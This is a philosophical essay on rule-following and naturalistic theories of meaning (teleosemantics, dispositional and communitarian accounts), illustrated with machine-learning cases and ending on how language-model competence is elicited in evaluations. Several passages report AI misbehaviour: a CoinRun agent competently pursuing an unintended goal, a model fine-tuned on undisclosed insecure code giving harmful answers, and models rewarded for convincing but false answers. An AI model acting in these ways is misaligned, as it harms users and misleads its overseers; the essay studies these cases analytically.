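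CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so an agent can practise on many of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded agents for getting the coin and trained them on levels where it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

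An agent that headed for the coin and one that headed for the right-hand end would have earned the same reward on every training level. The training record therefore fits both descriptions, much as Jones's past sums fit both addition and quaddition. VanLehn's textbooks had the same defect, because their two-column problems fitted two rules for borrowing.

The agent's behaviour could be described as a mistake about the coin or as success in getting to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call it *mis*generalization because the agent competently pursued a goal that its designers had not intended. That is a good reason for an engineer to call it a failure, but a reductive theory of content can't rely on the designers' intentions, any more than it can rely on the farmer's plans for Neil.

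Dretske's test for oxygen favours the second answer. The child who ignored rust had not learned to respond to oxygen, although every sample she saw contained it. Likewise, the agent seems not to have learned to respond to coins, although every training level ended with one, because it ignored a coin placed elsewhere. If anything inside the agent represented its goal, it represented something like *the right-hand end*, which the agent did reach.

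If content depends instead on what training rewarded, we get the opposite answer. Training would not have rewarded the agent for running past a misplaced coin, so by this standard its goal was the coin, and it made a mistake. We can say this without mentioning the designers' intentions, because we have the program that gave out the rewards.

The second standard gives the right result for Smith, whose teacher would have marked 28 wrong, but it is harder to accept for the agent. Smith uses "+" when she wants to know how much she has altogether, and she may thank the teacher who points out the missing 1. The agent has no comparable connection to coins. If it counts as pursuing them only because of what its reward program would have done, then a network could have any goal we chose to reward, however little that goal affected its behavior.

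This standard also moves the problem to the reward program. Suppose the program gives a point whenever the character touches something yellow, and only coins are yellow in the training levels. We can ask whether it rewards getting coins or touching yellow things. The code checks for yellow, so to say that it rewards getting coins, we have to mention what the programmer had in mind.

### More varied lessons

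An obvious remedy is to put the coin in different places during training. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were less likely to miss the coin if some of their training levels had it in a random position. Similarly, the farmer could have taught Neil at dusk as well as at midday, with some horsey-looking cows in the field.

Extra training examples rule out rival descriptions of the goal one at a time. Levels with coins in random places show that the goal isn't to reach the right-hand end, but they don't distinguish coins from yellow discs. An engineer may only need to exclude the alternatives that are likely to cause trouble, but a theory of meaning has to exclude all of them. We also can't choose the extra lessons by asking what the pupil would get wrong, because the lessons are supposed to determine what counts as wrong.

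Recent work on language models shows how much even a large set of examples can leave open. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues further trained a model to use outdated names for bird species. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and cited the telegraph as a recent invention. The examples fitted both the rule "use old names for birds" and the rule "answer as someone would have done in the nineteenth century". Because they concerned only birds, they couldn't show which rule the model should follow elsewhere.

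In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered coding requests with insecure code, without telling the user about the flaws. The resulting model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selection of questions unrelated to programming. The researchers then kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. A model trained on these examples did not become malicious in the same way.

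The second experiment supports Dretske's idea that the circumstances of learning matter, since the two models learned to write the same code in different circumstances and later behaved differently. But the training examples don't by themselves explain why either model behaved as it did. How a learner generalizes also depends on what it already knows, and a model that knew nothing about malice or the nineteenth century could hardly have generalized in these ways.

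A dispositionalist who appeals to history therefore needs to include how the learner tends to extend the examples. This would rule out some meanings that fit the lessons, because Jones would never have gone on from her first sums to quaddition. But Smith extended hers by adding each column and forgetting the carry. If we include that tendency, her lessons taught her carryless addition, and if we leave it out, the sums she practised fit both addition and carryless addition.

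## Biological function as the standard of correct use

Lessons could not settle what Smith means by "+", because she may have learned the wrong thing from them. Ruth Millikan appeals to evolutionary history instead. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she proposed that a belief can be false for much the same reason that a heart can be faulty. Both have functions that come from evolution, and both can fail to perform them. Philosophers call theories of this kind *teleosemantic*, from the Greek for "purpose" and "sign".

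### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring, who inherited similar hearts, so pumping helps to explain why hearts exist today. The thumping doesn't help to explain this, so pumping is the heart's function and the sound is a side effect. More generally, the function of a part is whatever earlier parts of that kind did that explains why animals continued to have them.

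A diseased heart that can no longer pump has lost the disposition to pump, but pumping is still its function. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) argues that accounts of function that leave out history handle such cases badly. Her own account provides a standard that a thing's actual behaviour can fail to meet, which the simple dispositional theory lacked.

This standard also seems to satisfy the ban on semantic terms, since we can describe births, deaths and inheritance without mentioning what anything means. But it may be circular in a different way. If something counts as a heart because of its function, and its function depends on what earlier hearts did, we may need to know the function before we can tell which earlier things were hearts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg answered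 this in 2012. We can follow a line of inheritance from parents to offspring and mark where selection for a certain effect began and ended, and neither step requires us to know the function beforehand. The method also explains why a penguin's flippers are not for flying, although its ancestors' wings were.

### From functions to truth

When a beaver senses danger, it splashes the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. Millikan calls the first beaver the *producer* of the signal and the others its *consumers*. To find out what the splash means, she asks what diving did for beavers in the past that explains why they still dive when they hear it. Diving saved their lives, but only when there was danger. Danger is therefore what Millikan calls a *Normal condition* for the response to do its job. A Normal condition is one that helps explain past successes, however rare they were,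 and the capital N distinguishes this sense from "usual". The splash means that there is danger, and it is false if there is none.

Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) analyses monkeys' calls in the same way, and the analysis also applies to states inside a single animal. When anything small, dark and moving crosses a frog's field of view, it causes a brain state that makes the frog dart out its tongue. On a simple dispositional theory, the state means *small, dark, moving thing*, so a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made no mistake. Millikan instead looks at the system that uses the state to catch prey. The state helped the frog's ancestors only when there was something nutritious where they snapped, so it means that there is frog food there. When a pellet rolls past, the condition that explains those earlier successes is missing, and the frog has misrepresented the pellet as food.

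### Mistakes by healthy animals

Suppose only one in every hundred rustles on a river bank comes from a wolf. A beaver that dives for no reason loses a minute's feeding, but one that ignores a wolf may be killed. Natural selection could therefore favour beavers that splash at every rustle. Ninety-nine out of a hundred splashes would be false alarms, even though nothing was wrong with the beavers.

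This case defeats one obvious way to use biology in a dispositional theory. Boghossian describes a proposal that conditions are ideal when our cognitive mechanisms are working as evolutionary biology implies they should. He finds it in a 1987 book by David Papineau and a manuscript by Fodor, who soon repudiated the idea. If biologists can describe proper working without semantic terms, the proposal meets the second of Boghossian's two requirements, but it fails the first, because these conditions don't exclude error. The beavers are working as selection shaped them, so on this proposal the splash would mean *rustle*. Neil's brain may also be working properly when he mistakes a currawong for a magpie. Warren's appeal to the conditions in which human minds evolved and developed has the same problem.

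Millikan's own theory doesn't rely on what the beaver would do in good conditions. Her "Normal conditions" are, in a sense, conditions in which the signal is true, since danger is one of them. But "whatever conditions make S right" was useless because we had to know what S meant before we could apply it. Millikan avoids this problem because we can discover that danger explains the success of diving without knowing what a splash means.

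Normal conditions don't make anyone a reliable judge either. In *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, her reply to Kripke, Millikan (1990) writes that "all biological devices are fallible devices, even when normal and healthy". Very few sperm reach an ovum, but their tails are still for reaching one. A biological device's success depends on things outside it, which it often can't control. Millikan therefore doesn't need conditions in which Neil could not be wrong, and she doesn't have to exclude his trust in the Pope. His belief is false because there is no magpie, provided that magpies are what explains the usefulness of such beliefs.

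Boghossian declines in a footnote to say whether Millikan's 1984 theory is among those he attacks. He gives no reason, but a good one would be that his argument from belief holism applies to theories that derive what a thinker means from what she would judge when she can't go wrong, and Millikan's is not obviously one of them. This helps a dispositionalist little, because Millikan agrees with Kripke that no set of dispositions could determine which answers are correct. If her theory succeeds, meaning may reduce to something natural, but not to dispositions.

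### The hoverfly's rule

The male hoverfly spends much of the day hovering in one spot, ready to dash after any female that passes. If he flew straight at her he would arrive too late, so he turns to intercept her. Females of his species are all about the same size and cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he always accelerates at about the same rate. The turn he needs therefore depends only on the position and speed of her image on his retina:

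turn = angle of the image − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180°

If the image is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second, the formula gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, or a turn of 130° to the other side. The biologists Collett and Land found that males follow it whether the target is a female, a dried pea or a flying block of wood.

Presumably the hoverfly doesn't consult the formula, so there is no inner instruction for Kripke's sceptic to reinterpret. Millikan says that the fly has an *unexpressed purpose* to conform to the formula, because conforming is how his ancestors met their mates. A blind male has this purpose too, although he has no disposition to make the turn. The formula also covers combinations of angle and speed that no hoverfly has ever encountered, just as addition covers sums that Jones has never done.

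Millikan calls this formula a *proximal* rule, since it concerns what happens at the surface of the fly's body. Following it is a means of following a *distal* rule about the world beyond, "If you see a female, catch it." The male's behaviour fits a third rule, "Chase anything that takes up about half a degree of your view," much better than it fits the distal one. But he did not evolve to follow that third rule, since his ancestors left no descendants by chasing birds. So a male that chases a bird is following the proximal rule perfectly and failing to follow the distal one. Similarly, the walker who calls a cow "horse" on a dark night may have responded to the dim light exactly as a healthy person should and still be wrong about the animal.

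The sceptic will look for another rule that fits the same history. Suppose that no male hoverfly ever caught a female whose image moved at between 500° and 510° per second. Every success then also fits what Millikan calls the quoverfly rule, which is to stay put at those speeds and follow the formula at all others. She answers that the exception does not help explain the successes. Similarly, a fur-lined coat keeps its wearer warm because it is fur-lined, and adding "in winter" would not improve the explanation.

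Millikan then supposes that every normal hoverfly has a blind spot for those speeds and never reacts to them. The quoverfly rule now fits the dispositions of the whole species. But the flies' purpose is still not to follow that rule, because staying put never helped any of them reproduce. On her theory, every member of a species can therefore make the same systematic error. To count this as an error, a dispositionalist would have to find circumstances in which the flies did better, and there may not be any.

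Millikan admits that her answer to the quoverfly rule assumes a real difference between natural properties and artificial ones like Nelson Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that we examine before a certain date and find green, and to other things if they are blue. Someone who found such properties natural might think that the formula had the exception and the quoverfly rule did not. Kowalenko observes that many naturalistic replies to Kripke assume that Goodman's puzzle has a solution, and argues that the two puzzles are too closely connected for this assumption to be safe.

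Millikan replies that Goodman asks how we could know which properties are basic, while Kripke asks what meaning consists in. If that is Kripke's question, as Boghossian also thinks, Millikan's assumption that some properties are basic seems fair. Anyone who says that tiredness caused Jones's slip already relies on a distinction between real causes and gerrymandered ones.

### Purposes that nobody inherits

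None of Jones's ancestors had more children because they could add 68 and 57, so Millikan must explain how an animal can acquire new purposes. Her example is a rat, which inherits a mechanism whose function is to make it avoid the taste of anything it ate a few hours before falling ill. If the rat eats soap and becomes ill, avoiding the taste of soap becomes one of its purposes, even if no rat has ever tasted soap before. Millikan calls such functions *derived*, because they come from the functions of the mechanisms that produce them. A circus poodle that rides a bicycle for its dinner has acquired a new purpose in the same way.

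Derived functions also help with an objection that Justin Garson raised in 2019. He complained that no mechanism evolved to make animals respond in a particular way to microwave ovens or celebrities, so teleosemantics can't explain how we think about them (quoted by Roloff in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*). But a mechanism for learning may have evolved to fit an animal to whatever it encounters. Other teleosemanticists treat learning as a further kind of selection, in which success preserves habits instead of genes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is unsettled how broadly to define such selection processes.

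Millikan supposes that humans have very general inborn principles of concept formation, and that these, together with ordinary arithmetic lessons, determine that people mean addition by "plus". She leaves it to psychologists to discover the principles. Asked how we know that we don't all mean quus, she answers that if we did, "plus" would mean quus, and we would report the fact by saying "we all mean plus". This is true, but it doesn't show how the lessons determine one function and exclude the other.

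Smith's case is a harder test. Millikan says the rat acquires the purpose of avoiding soap even if an infection caused its illness and soap is harmless to rats. Similarly, if people inherit a mechanism whose function is to make them repeat whatever procedure they extract from their lessons, then Smith has acquired the purpose of adding without carrying, and she fulfils it when she answers 28.

But the rat also has the more distal purpose of avoiding poison, and refusing soap doesn't help it do that. Similarly, Smith may have the purpose of finding out how many things there are altogether, and her procedure is a poor way to do that. Millikan thinks that truth depends on these distal purposes, and that the rules we follow in judging from our evidence are only fallible means to them. On this view, Smith could follow her method perfectly and still give a false answer.

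That distal purpose could come from the history of the practice, since Millikan allows that practices can acquire functions because people copy them. People have presumably passed on the sign "+" for centuries because the answers agreed with what they found when they counted their coats and coins. Answers like 28 did not help the sign spread among shopkeepers. In a cipher office, however, the sign was useful because clerks added without carrying. These two histories would distinguish Smith from a cipher clerk even if their brains worked alike, and even if nothing could ever dispose Smith to say 38.

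This explains Smith's mistake better than any theory based on her dispositions has. It remains a sketch, since the history of a sign is much harder to trace than the mating of flies, and pupils may also have copied "+" because their teachers insisted on it. But it specifies what kind of fact would make 28 wrong without first assuming that Smith means addition.

### "Fly" or "small dark thing"?

Fodor became a sharp critic of teleosemantics. He imagines that all the small, dark, moving things around the frog's ancestors were flies. Snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would then have been equally useful, so nothing in the frog's history would determine whether its detector has the function of detecting flies or small, dark, moving things.

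The usual reply is that a function depends on what caused a trait to spread. A heart's pumping and thumping always occur together too, but only the pumping kept animals alive. This answers Fodor's general point, but Neander pointed out that it leaves the frog's case open, because both properties played a causal part. The fly's size, colour and movement triggered the tongue, and its nutrients fed the frog. She compares this to a gene that changes an antelope's haemoglobin so that the animal takes up more oxygen, can live on higher ground and finds richer pasture. Each of these effects helps to explain why the gene spread.

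Teleosemanticists therefore have to say which link fixes content, and they disagree. Neander chooses the one the frog's visual system has the function of *responding* to. The system can't detect nutrients, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to them. On her view, the state represents something small, dark and moving, so a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen it correctly, while a brain-damaged frog that tries to eat the experimenter's hand has misperceived the hand. She argues that scientists who study frog vision need contents of this sort. Like Millikan, Nicholas Shea (2007) allows functions to concern effects, but he thinks a theory may add a separate requirement about the information a state carries.

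Papineau begins with desires, which he says represent the effects that selection favoured them for producing. A belief is then true if acting on it would satisfy the desire behind the action. If someone goes to the fridge because she wants food, the belief that guides her is true if the fridge contains food.

The choice greatly affects the error objection. If we extended Neander's standard to Neil, a currawong that affected his eyes just as a magpie does would fall under his symbol, for the same reason that the pellet falls under the frog's. Neander avoids this result by applying her standard only to sensory states, but she then needs another account of how "magpie" gets its meaning. Millikan's standard can distinguish a thing from its lookalikes, because what makes a thing useful may differ from how it looks.

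The same feature produces odd results. In 1992, Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, in whom a mutation produces a certain brain state whenever they see something red. They enjoy the sight, so they climb a hill every morning to watch the sunrise, which happens to keep them away from the snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps the kimu avoid the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like *fewer snorf this way*, although a kimu might not recognize a snorf standing in front of it. Pietroski adds that if we planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would walk over to it.

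Millikan accepts this result. She thinks that what an animal represents can differ from what triggers the representation, since otherwise a tortoise could never represent something as food. Her point about tortoises is reasonable, but most people would still say that the kimu like red. Critics also ask why the frog's state doesn't mean *uninfected food with no crow nearby*, since a frog that met a crow would not have survived its meal. Millikan can exclude constant background conditions such as gravity, because the state has to vary with whatever it represents. But crows and infections come and go, so she needs another reason to exclude them.

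### Jones's accidental double

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling an exact replica of a living person. Suppose that person is Jones. The replica has all of Jones's dispositions and answers 68 + 57 with 125, but it has no ancestors and has never been taught anything. On Millikan's theory, none of its parts has a function, so it means nothing by "+" and makes no mistake if it gets tired and says 115.

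Many people find this hard to believe. Godfrey-Smith (1998) says in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* that these theories are controversial because they make the content of an organism's present thoughts depend on its history. Defenders usually reply that they are trying to discover what meaning is, as chemists discovered what water is. Our everyday skill at recognizing thoughts doesn't make us experts on their nature, and something might resemble a thought without being one, just as the lookalike XYZ resembles water. If learning is a form of selection, the replica might begin to mean things once it had learned from a few successes.

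On a dispositional theory, the replica means whatever Jones means, because the two have the same dispositions. This is the more natural answer, but it follows only because the theory leaves out history, and Millikan relied on history to say that the hoverflies with the blind spot were all wrong.

### Training as a kind of selection

Language models have a history in which success shaped what they do, although they don't evolve. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière draw on teleosemantic ideas to ask how the internal states of a system that has learned only from text, and that computes with long lists of numbers, could be about anything outside the text. They answer that a state can refer to something in the world if it stands in the right causal relations to it and has acquired the right function through a history of selection. They think that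 some models meet this condition without a camera or a body, especially models that engineers have trained further on human judgements of their answers.

It is debatable whether training is selection in the relevant sense. Natural selection preserves some variants and eliminates others, whereas most training repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a single network. But conditioning also modifies a single animal, and several teleosemanticists accept that conditioning can create functions. If they are right, excluding training merely because it happens in a computer would be hard to justify.

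The frog's problem then returns. A model that learns to predict text does better when it predicts what people actually wrote, including their misconceptions. If many people have written that a certain bird is a magpie when it is a currawong, "magpie" is the successful prediction. A fact about the text then explains the model's success, and by that standard the model has made no mistake. When people reward answers that they judge to be true, truth more plausibly explains the model's success. But they also reward false answers that convince them, so approval and truth are both part of the model's history, just as the look of the fly and its nutrients are both part of the frog's.

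Millikan could say that approval is only a proximal means, and that the distal purpose is truth. For the hoverfly, she had a reason to look past the moving image, since only real females produced offspring. But in a model's training, approval changes the network whether or not the answer is true. To make truth the standard, we would have to include the engineers' reasons for choosing this form of training, which involve their intentions. Such a standard might still explain what a model's states mean if we take it for granted that people mean things, but it could not be part of a reductive theory of meaning in general.

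## Dispositions to accept correction

Millikan explains Smith's mistake by appealing to the history of the plus sign. A dispositionalist can't use that history, but can appeal to Smith's willingness to take an answer back. If her teacher has her count two piles of 19 counters, she will get 38 and cross out her first answer, 28. Perhaps what she means by "+" depends on the answer she would settle on after checking and listening to other people, even if she first writes a different one.

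This view doesn't require us to find conditions in which Smith can't make mistakes, or a hidden mechanism for carrying in her brain. She can fail to carry every time, even when sober and well rested, and still mean addition, as long as she would retract her answers when corrected. The view also distinguishes her from a cipher clerk who adds without carrying, since he expects to count 38 counters and sees no reason to change his answer of 28.

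It is hard to say what qualifies as a check, though. If Smith goes through her columns again, she gets 28 again, so her answer survives that check but not counting. We can't rank counting above column addition, because with larger numbers most people trust column addition more. Someone who adds 2975 and 1828 in columns, gets 4803 and then counts 4802 counters will assume she miscounted. Checks can also mislead. If a conjuror slipped two extra counters into the piles, Smith would settle on 40.

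### The stubborn and the suggestible

Kripke considered whether other people's corrections might reveal which function a speaker means. He objected that some people never learn, however often others correct them. Suppose a classmate of Smith's also never carries, and answers 28 where the sum is 38. When he counts 38 counters, he accuses the teacher of cheating and keeps his answer. According to the correction view, the classmate means carryless addition and Smith means addition, although they had the same lessons and use the sign for the same purposes. It seems more natural to say that they mean the same thing and that the classmate is more stubborn.

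Some people accept correction too easily. Jones answers 68 + 57 with 125, a confident stranger tells her the answer is 115, and she changes hers. If every correction she accepts counts toward what she means, the right answer for her is whatever the last person told her. We could count only the right corrections, but a right correction is one that brings her answer into line with the function she means, and the corrections were supposed to determine which function that is.

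A dispositionalist might include all corrections, right and wrong, and ask which ones last. Jones will probably go back to 125 when she next does the sum on her own, but Smith won't go back to 28 once she has learned to carry. We can observe this difference without first deciding which answer is right, and it gives the right result for many suggestible people.

But it doesn't account for the stubborn classmate, and some corrections last for bad reasons. If the Pope tells Neil that a currawong is a magpie, Neil may never change his mind. A blow to the head that left Jones unable to carry digits would also change her answers permanently. To exclude the blow, we would have to explain why it interferes with her use of "+" while a lesson improves Smith's.

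### Blackburn's extended dispositions

Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, thinks that Kripke's objection from error ignores the dispositions that surround a speaker's first answer. Someone who calculates is disposed to withdraw answers and substitute others, as well as to give them. Blackburn suggests that these *extended dispositions* may determine which function she means:

By "+" Jones means the function φ that accords with her extended dispositions.

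An answer z = φ(x, y) accords with them if and only if:

(i) it is the answer she is disposed to give and retain after investigation, or

(ii) it is the answer she would accept if she repeated, several times, procedures she is disposed to use, even if she is not disposed to repeat them that many times.

Condition (i) allows for mistakes, and condition (ii) covers sums that are too long for Smith. Blackburn agrees with Kripke that nothing in an adding machine itself determines which of its answers are faults. But he thinks a dispositional theory can still work if it includes more than the simple disposition to give answers. For example, Smith, unlike a pocket calculator, reacts when somebody sets out counters beside her.

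He also doubts that anyone could follow a deviant rule without it affecting the rest of their behaviour. His example is a bricklayer whose foreman tells him to add bricks to a stack two at a time. If the bricklayer takes this to mean two at a time up to 1,000 and four at a time after that, he may object at once, because he can't carry four bricks.

Smith's reaction to the counters is evidence of the same kind, but in her case Blackburn's two conditions conflict. For 19 + 19, condition (i) selects 38. Nobody could set out the counters for a sum with forty columns. If Smith repeats the procedure she is disposed to use, she will leave out every carry, so condition (ii) selects the carryless sum. The theory therefore seems to imply that she means a function that agrees with addition for small numbers but not for large ones, much like quaddition. Blackburn could answer that she is disposed to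 change her procedure once she has seen it fail, and that we should repeat the revised procedure. But she would have that procedure only after a lesson in carrying.

A lesson can teach someone a new use for a sign as well as correct an old one. Suppose the cipher clerk moves to the accounts department, where a colleague tells him to carry. He will now answer 19 + 19 with 38 too, but his earlier answers were not mistakes. So a disposition to say 38 after a lesson doesn't show that someone meant addition before it.

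Smith will also go back and change last week's homework, whereas the clerk will leave his old messages alone. But he would change them too if the cipher office decided to convert its files to ordinary addition. We would say that he was converting his answers and Smith was correcting hers, because only she thinks her old answers were wrong. A reductive theory can't draw this distinction unless it can identify the belief that an answer is wrong without mentioning what the belief is about. Lewis's method of defining mental states together might make that possible, but the dispositionalist would then need a theory of belief before he could say what a correction is.

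Blackburn thinks that dispositions can provide standards for selecting the function a speaker means, but not an account of what it is for her to be faithful to that function. He therefore claims less for his proposal than a reductionist would want.

### Finding out what went wrong

Philip Pettit gave disagreement a larger role in *The reality of rule-following* (1990). When two people respond differently to the same thing, or one person does so at different times, they look for a factor that disturbed one of the responses. On Pettit's account, the favourable conditions for using a word are whatever conditions survive this practice.

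The walker, for example, calls an animal a horse at night and a cow the next morning, and she blames the dark. After enough cases like this, speakers learn to discount what they say when they are in the dark, drunk or looking through tinted glass. Philosophers do not have to list the disturbing factors in advance, and speakers can add new ones. If Neil's neighbour says that the bird is a currawong, and they trace the disagreement to Neil's trust in the Pope, they can start to discount that too. The account also suggests an answer to Guardo, who asked what privileges Jones's sober dispositions over her drunken ones. Jones and her friends themselves privilege the sober ones, although Guardo could still ask why that should settle what is correct.

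The walker can't tell from the discrepancy alone which of her two responses to distrust. She presumably blames the dark because people agree more often in daylight and what they say then fits better with what they hear and touch. A reductionist can mention both of these facts.

He has a harder time saying what makes two responses discrepant. When the cipher clerk writes 28 and an accountant writes 38, they don't disagree, because they use "+" for different functions. But when Smith writes 28 and the accountant writes 38, they do disagree. So we seem to need to know what people mean before we can tell which differences call for an explanation. One could reply that Smith and the accountant *treat* their answers as conflicting, while the clerk and the accountant do not. But treating two answers as conflicting seems to involve believing that they can't both be right.

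Perhaps we could describe the practice mechanically. Imagine a heating system that compares the readings of several thermometers, ignores any reading far from the others and tests that thermometer for a fault. The system has no beliefs about error. But it would also ignore an accurate reading from a thermometer in the hot-water tank. An engineer would leave that thermometer out of the comparison because he knows what it is there to measure.

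Pettit may not need a mechanical description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies his 1990 account as a form of non-reductionism, on which at least some rule-following requires interaction with other people. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following* (2023), Pettit asks how people can use a word to track a property if they cannot define the word. He answers that they do so as a by-product of practices common across our species, namely sensitization, joint action, and teaching and learning. Pettit says that the essay might be seen as a response to Alexander Miller, who suggested in 2018 that Pettit's story might be circular because it presupposed rule-following.

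Sensitization is a promising place to start, since an animal can become sensitive to a property without having any view about correctness. Teaching is less promising for a reductionist because, as Fodor objected to Dretske, it relies on the teacher's intentions.

Hannah Ginsborg tries to describe a speaker's sense of getting things right without assuming that the speaker already grasps a standard. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, Ginsborg thinks that a speaker means something by a word if she is disposed to apply it in certain contexts and takes her use of it to be appropriate. The correct applications are the ones she is disposed to regard as appropriate. Ginsborg treats appropriateness as primitive, so her account is only partly reductive. It also leaves Smith's case unresolved, because Smith takes 28 to be appropriate when she writes it and 38 to be appropriate after she has counted.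 We would again have to give priority to correction in order to prefer the later attitude.

### Corrections that make things worse

Jussi Haukioja explains this priority by appealing to *higher-order* dispositions, which are dispositions to revise one's other responses. Smith has a first-order disposition to write 28, but she also has a higher-order disposition to give up that answer, and eventually the method that produced it, when counting the counters gives a different result. If the higher-order disposition takes priority, she means addition.

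But people can also be disposed to revise their answers for the worse. Suppose Jones has a brother who adds correctly but believes that two odd numbers always make an odd number. When he looks over his homework, he notices that 19 + 19 = 38 breaks this rule, and he changes the answer to 39. He does the same for every pair of odd numbers. His first answers fit addition, while his considered answers fit a function that adds an extra 1 whenever both numbers are odd. He still means addition, and nobody would conclude from his revisions that he means the second function.

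A dispositionalist can reply that the brother would give up his rule about odd numbers if someone showed him the counters. This is a disposition to revise his way of revising, and it could also be mistaken. We could appeal to still higher-level dispositions until his answers stopped changing. But an answer can stop changing without being right, as the stubborn classmate's did at 28.

The answer a person reaches may also depend on the order in which he meets the evidence. If the brother had begun with the counters, he might never have adopted the rule. If he had first heard it from a teacher he revered, he might have decided that he was bad at counting. We could ask which answer he would reach after considering all the evidence in every possible order, but we would have to exclude conjurors and false authorities, and we would then be describing ideal conditions for correction. Boghossian's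 argument from belief holism applies to these conditions too, because whether a person accepts a correction depends on what else he believes. Smith, for example, gives up her answer of 28 only because she trusts her counting and doesn't suspect the teacher of a trick.

### Correction by everyone

If one person's corrections can be wrong, we might count the corrections of more people, up to everyone who uses the word. Using a word correctly would then just mean agreeing with the community. In the version Crispin Wright published in 1980, which Boghossian quotes, no individual can make sense of correct use on their own, and for the community itself "there is no authority, so no standard to meet".

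This theory easily handles the cases of Smith and her classmate, since nearly everyone else answers 19 + 19 with 38. It doesn't matter whether either of them would accept the correction. Kripke's sceptical solution also uses agreement, but only to specify when people may ascribe a meaning to a speaker, not to explain what makes an answer correct.

Boghossian points out that the communitarian has to rely on all of the community's actual dispositions. The theory was a response to the difficulty of separating one person's correct dispositions from her mistaken ones, and separating the community's correct dispositions from its mistaken ones would raise the same difficulty. Boghossian then returns to the cow that he mistakes for a horse on a dark night, and asks what would prevent it from fooling 17,000 people just like him. On the communitarian's theory, their word "horse" would then mean *horse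 or cow*, and most other words would get the wrong meaning in the same way.

The communitarian can reply that he is replacing the ordinary notion of truth, on which a whole community can be wrong, rather than trying to capture it. He does so because he thinks Kripke's problem has shown that no better notion of correctness is available. Wright (1984) repeats the view from his earlier book that, where objective meaning is concerned, the community ultimately does no better than someone with a private language. The 17,000 people who seem to be wrong about the cow are then no objection to the communitarian, because he has given up the sense in which they could all be wrong.

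Boghossian grants that when people agree without colluding, their agreement usually gives others some reason to accept what they say, though not a decisive one. He leaves open how much of logic would survive the replacement. His main objection is still that the theory assigns the wrong meanings to most words.

The communitarian could call this objection question-begging, since it relies on the meanings we ordinarily take words to have. But the community's own dispositions conflict. In the morning, the same 17,000 people will see the animal clearly, call it a cow and take back what they said. They agree with one another on both occasions, so agreement alone doesn't settle whether the animal is a horse. If the communitarian prefers the morning's answer because people withdraw the other one, he is relying on correction and no longer counts all the community's dispositions equally. The walker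 would take back her "horse" in the morning even if she lived alone, and Boghossian observes that once we select among dispositions, we have no obvious reason to consider the community's instead of the individual's.

Blackburn argues that a community is no better placed than an individual to answer Kripke's sceptic. He compares its members to the successive stages of one person's life. The sceptic asks what makes Jones faithful today to the rule she followed yesterday, and can equally ask what makes one speaker faithful to the rule that another follows. The speakers' agreement so far fits deviant rules as well as the ordinary one.

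Agreement can sometimes itself provide the standard of correctness. Blackburn imagines an orchestra in which there is no right way to play an instrument by itself, but a player who hits a dissonant note is wrong because it clashes with everyone else's. He thinks judgement is different, because if everyone around him suddenly started saying that 57 + 68 is 5, he would still be right to say 125.

Correction does not seem to require other people either. Blackburn borrows Michael Dummett's example of a man, alone on an island since birth, who finds a Rubik's cube and learns to solve it. He can solve it at will, perhaps with the help of diagrams he has drawn. When a corner ends up in the wrong place, he can consult his diagrams and try again, although nobody has ever agreed or disagreed with him. We naturally call this correcting a mistake because we assume he is trying to solve the cube. A reductive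 theory would have to explain, without that assumption, what makes the corner's position wrong.

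## Measuring a language model's competence by its best elicited behaviour

People who test language models choose the problems and the right answers, so they can mark a model's sums without first working out what, if anything, it means by "+". In the same way, someone could decide for herself what counts as a solved Rubik's cube and measure how often the man on the island solves his, without a theory of what he intends. But testers still need an idea of good conditions, because a model that fails a task under some conditions often succeeds under others.

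*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) adapts Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to machines. A system's performance is how closely its behaviour meets some standard of success, and its competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard "under ideal conditions".

### Why a failed test is weak evidence

A language model processes text as short pieces called tokens. It calculates how probable each token is as the next one, and another program picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against diagnosing a weakness from a single failed item. The failure may have been due to chance, the question may have been ambiguous, or the marking program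 may have misread the answer.

Asking again deals with bad luck, but consistent failures can also be misleading. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether models were sensitive to grammar. They either showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked which was better, or compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. The second method often produced better results, because a model can favour grammatical sentences without being able to answer questions about grammar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about tests of whether a model can keep track of someone's false belief. A model that can't reply in the required format may still give the right completion a higher probability.

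*Elicitation* is whatever testers do to bring out a model's best performance. They can reword the question, add worked examples, or let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. They can allow it more computation, let it run programs, or train it further. They can also change the *harness*, the software that passes information to the model, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

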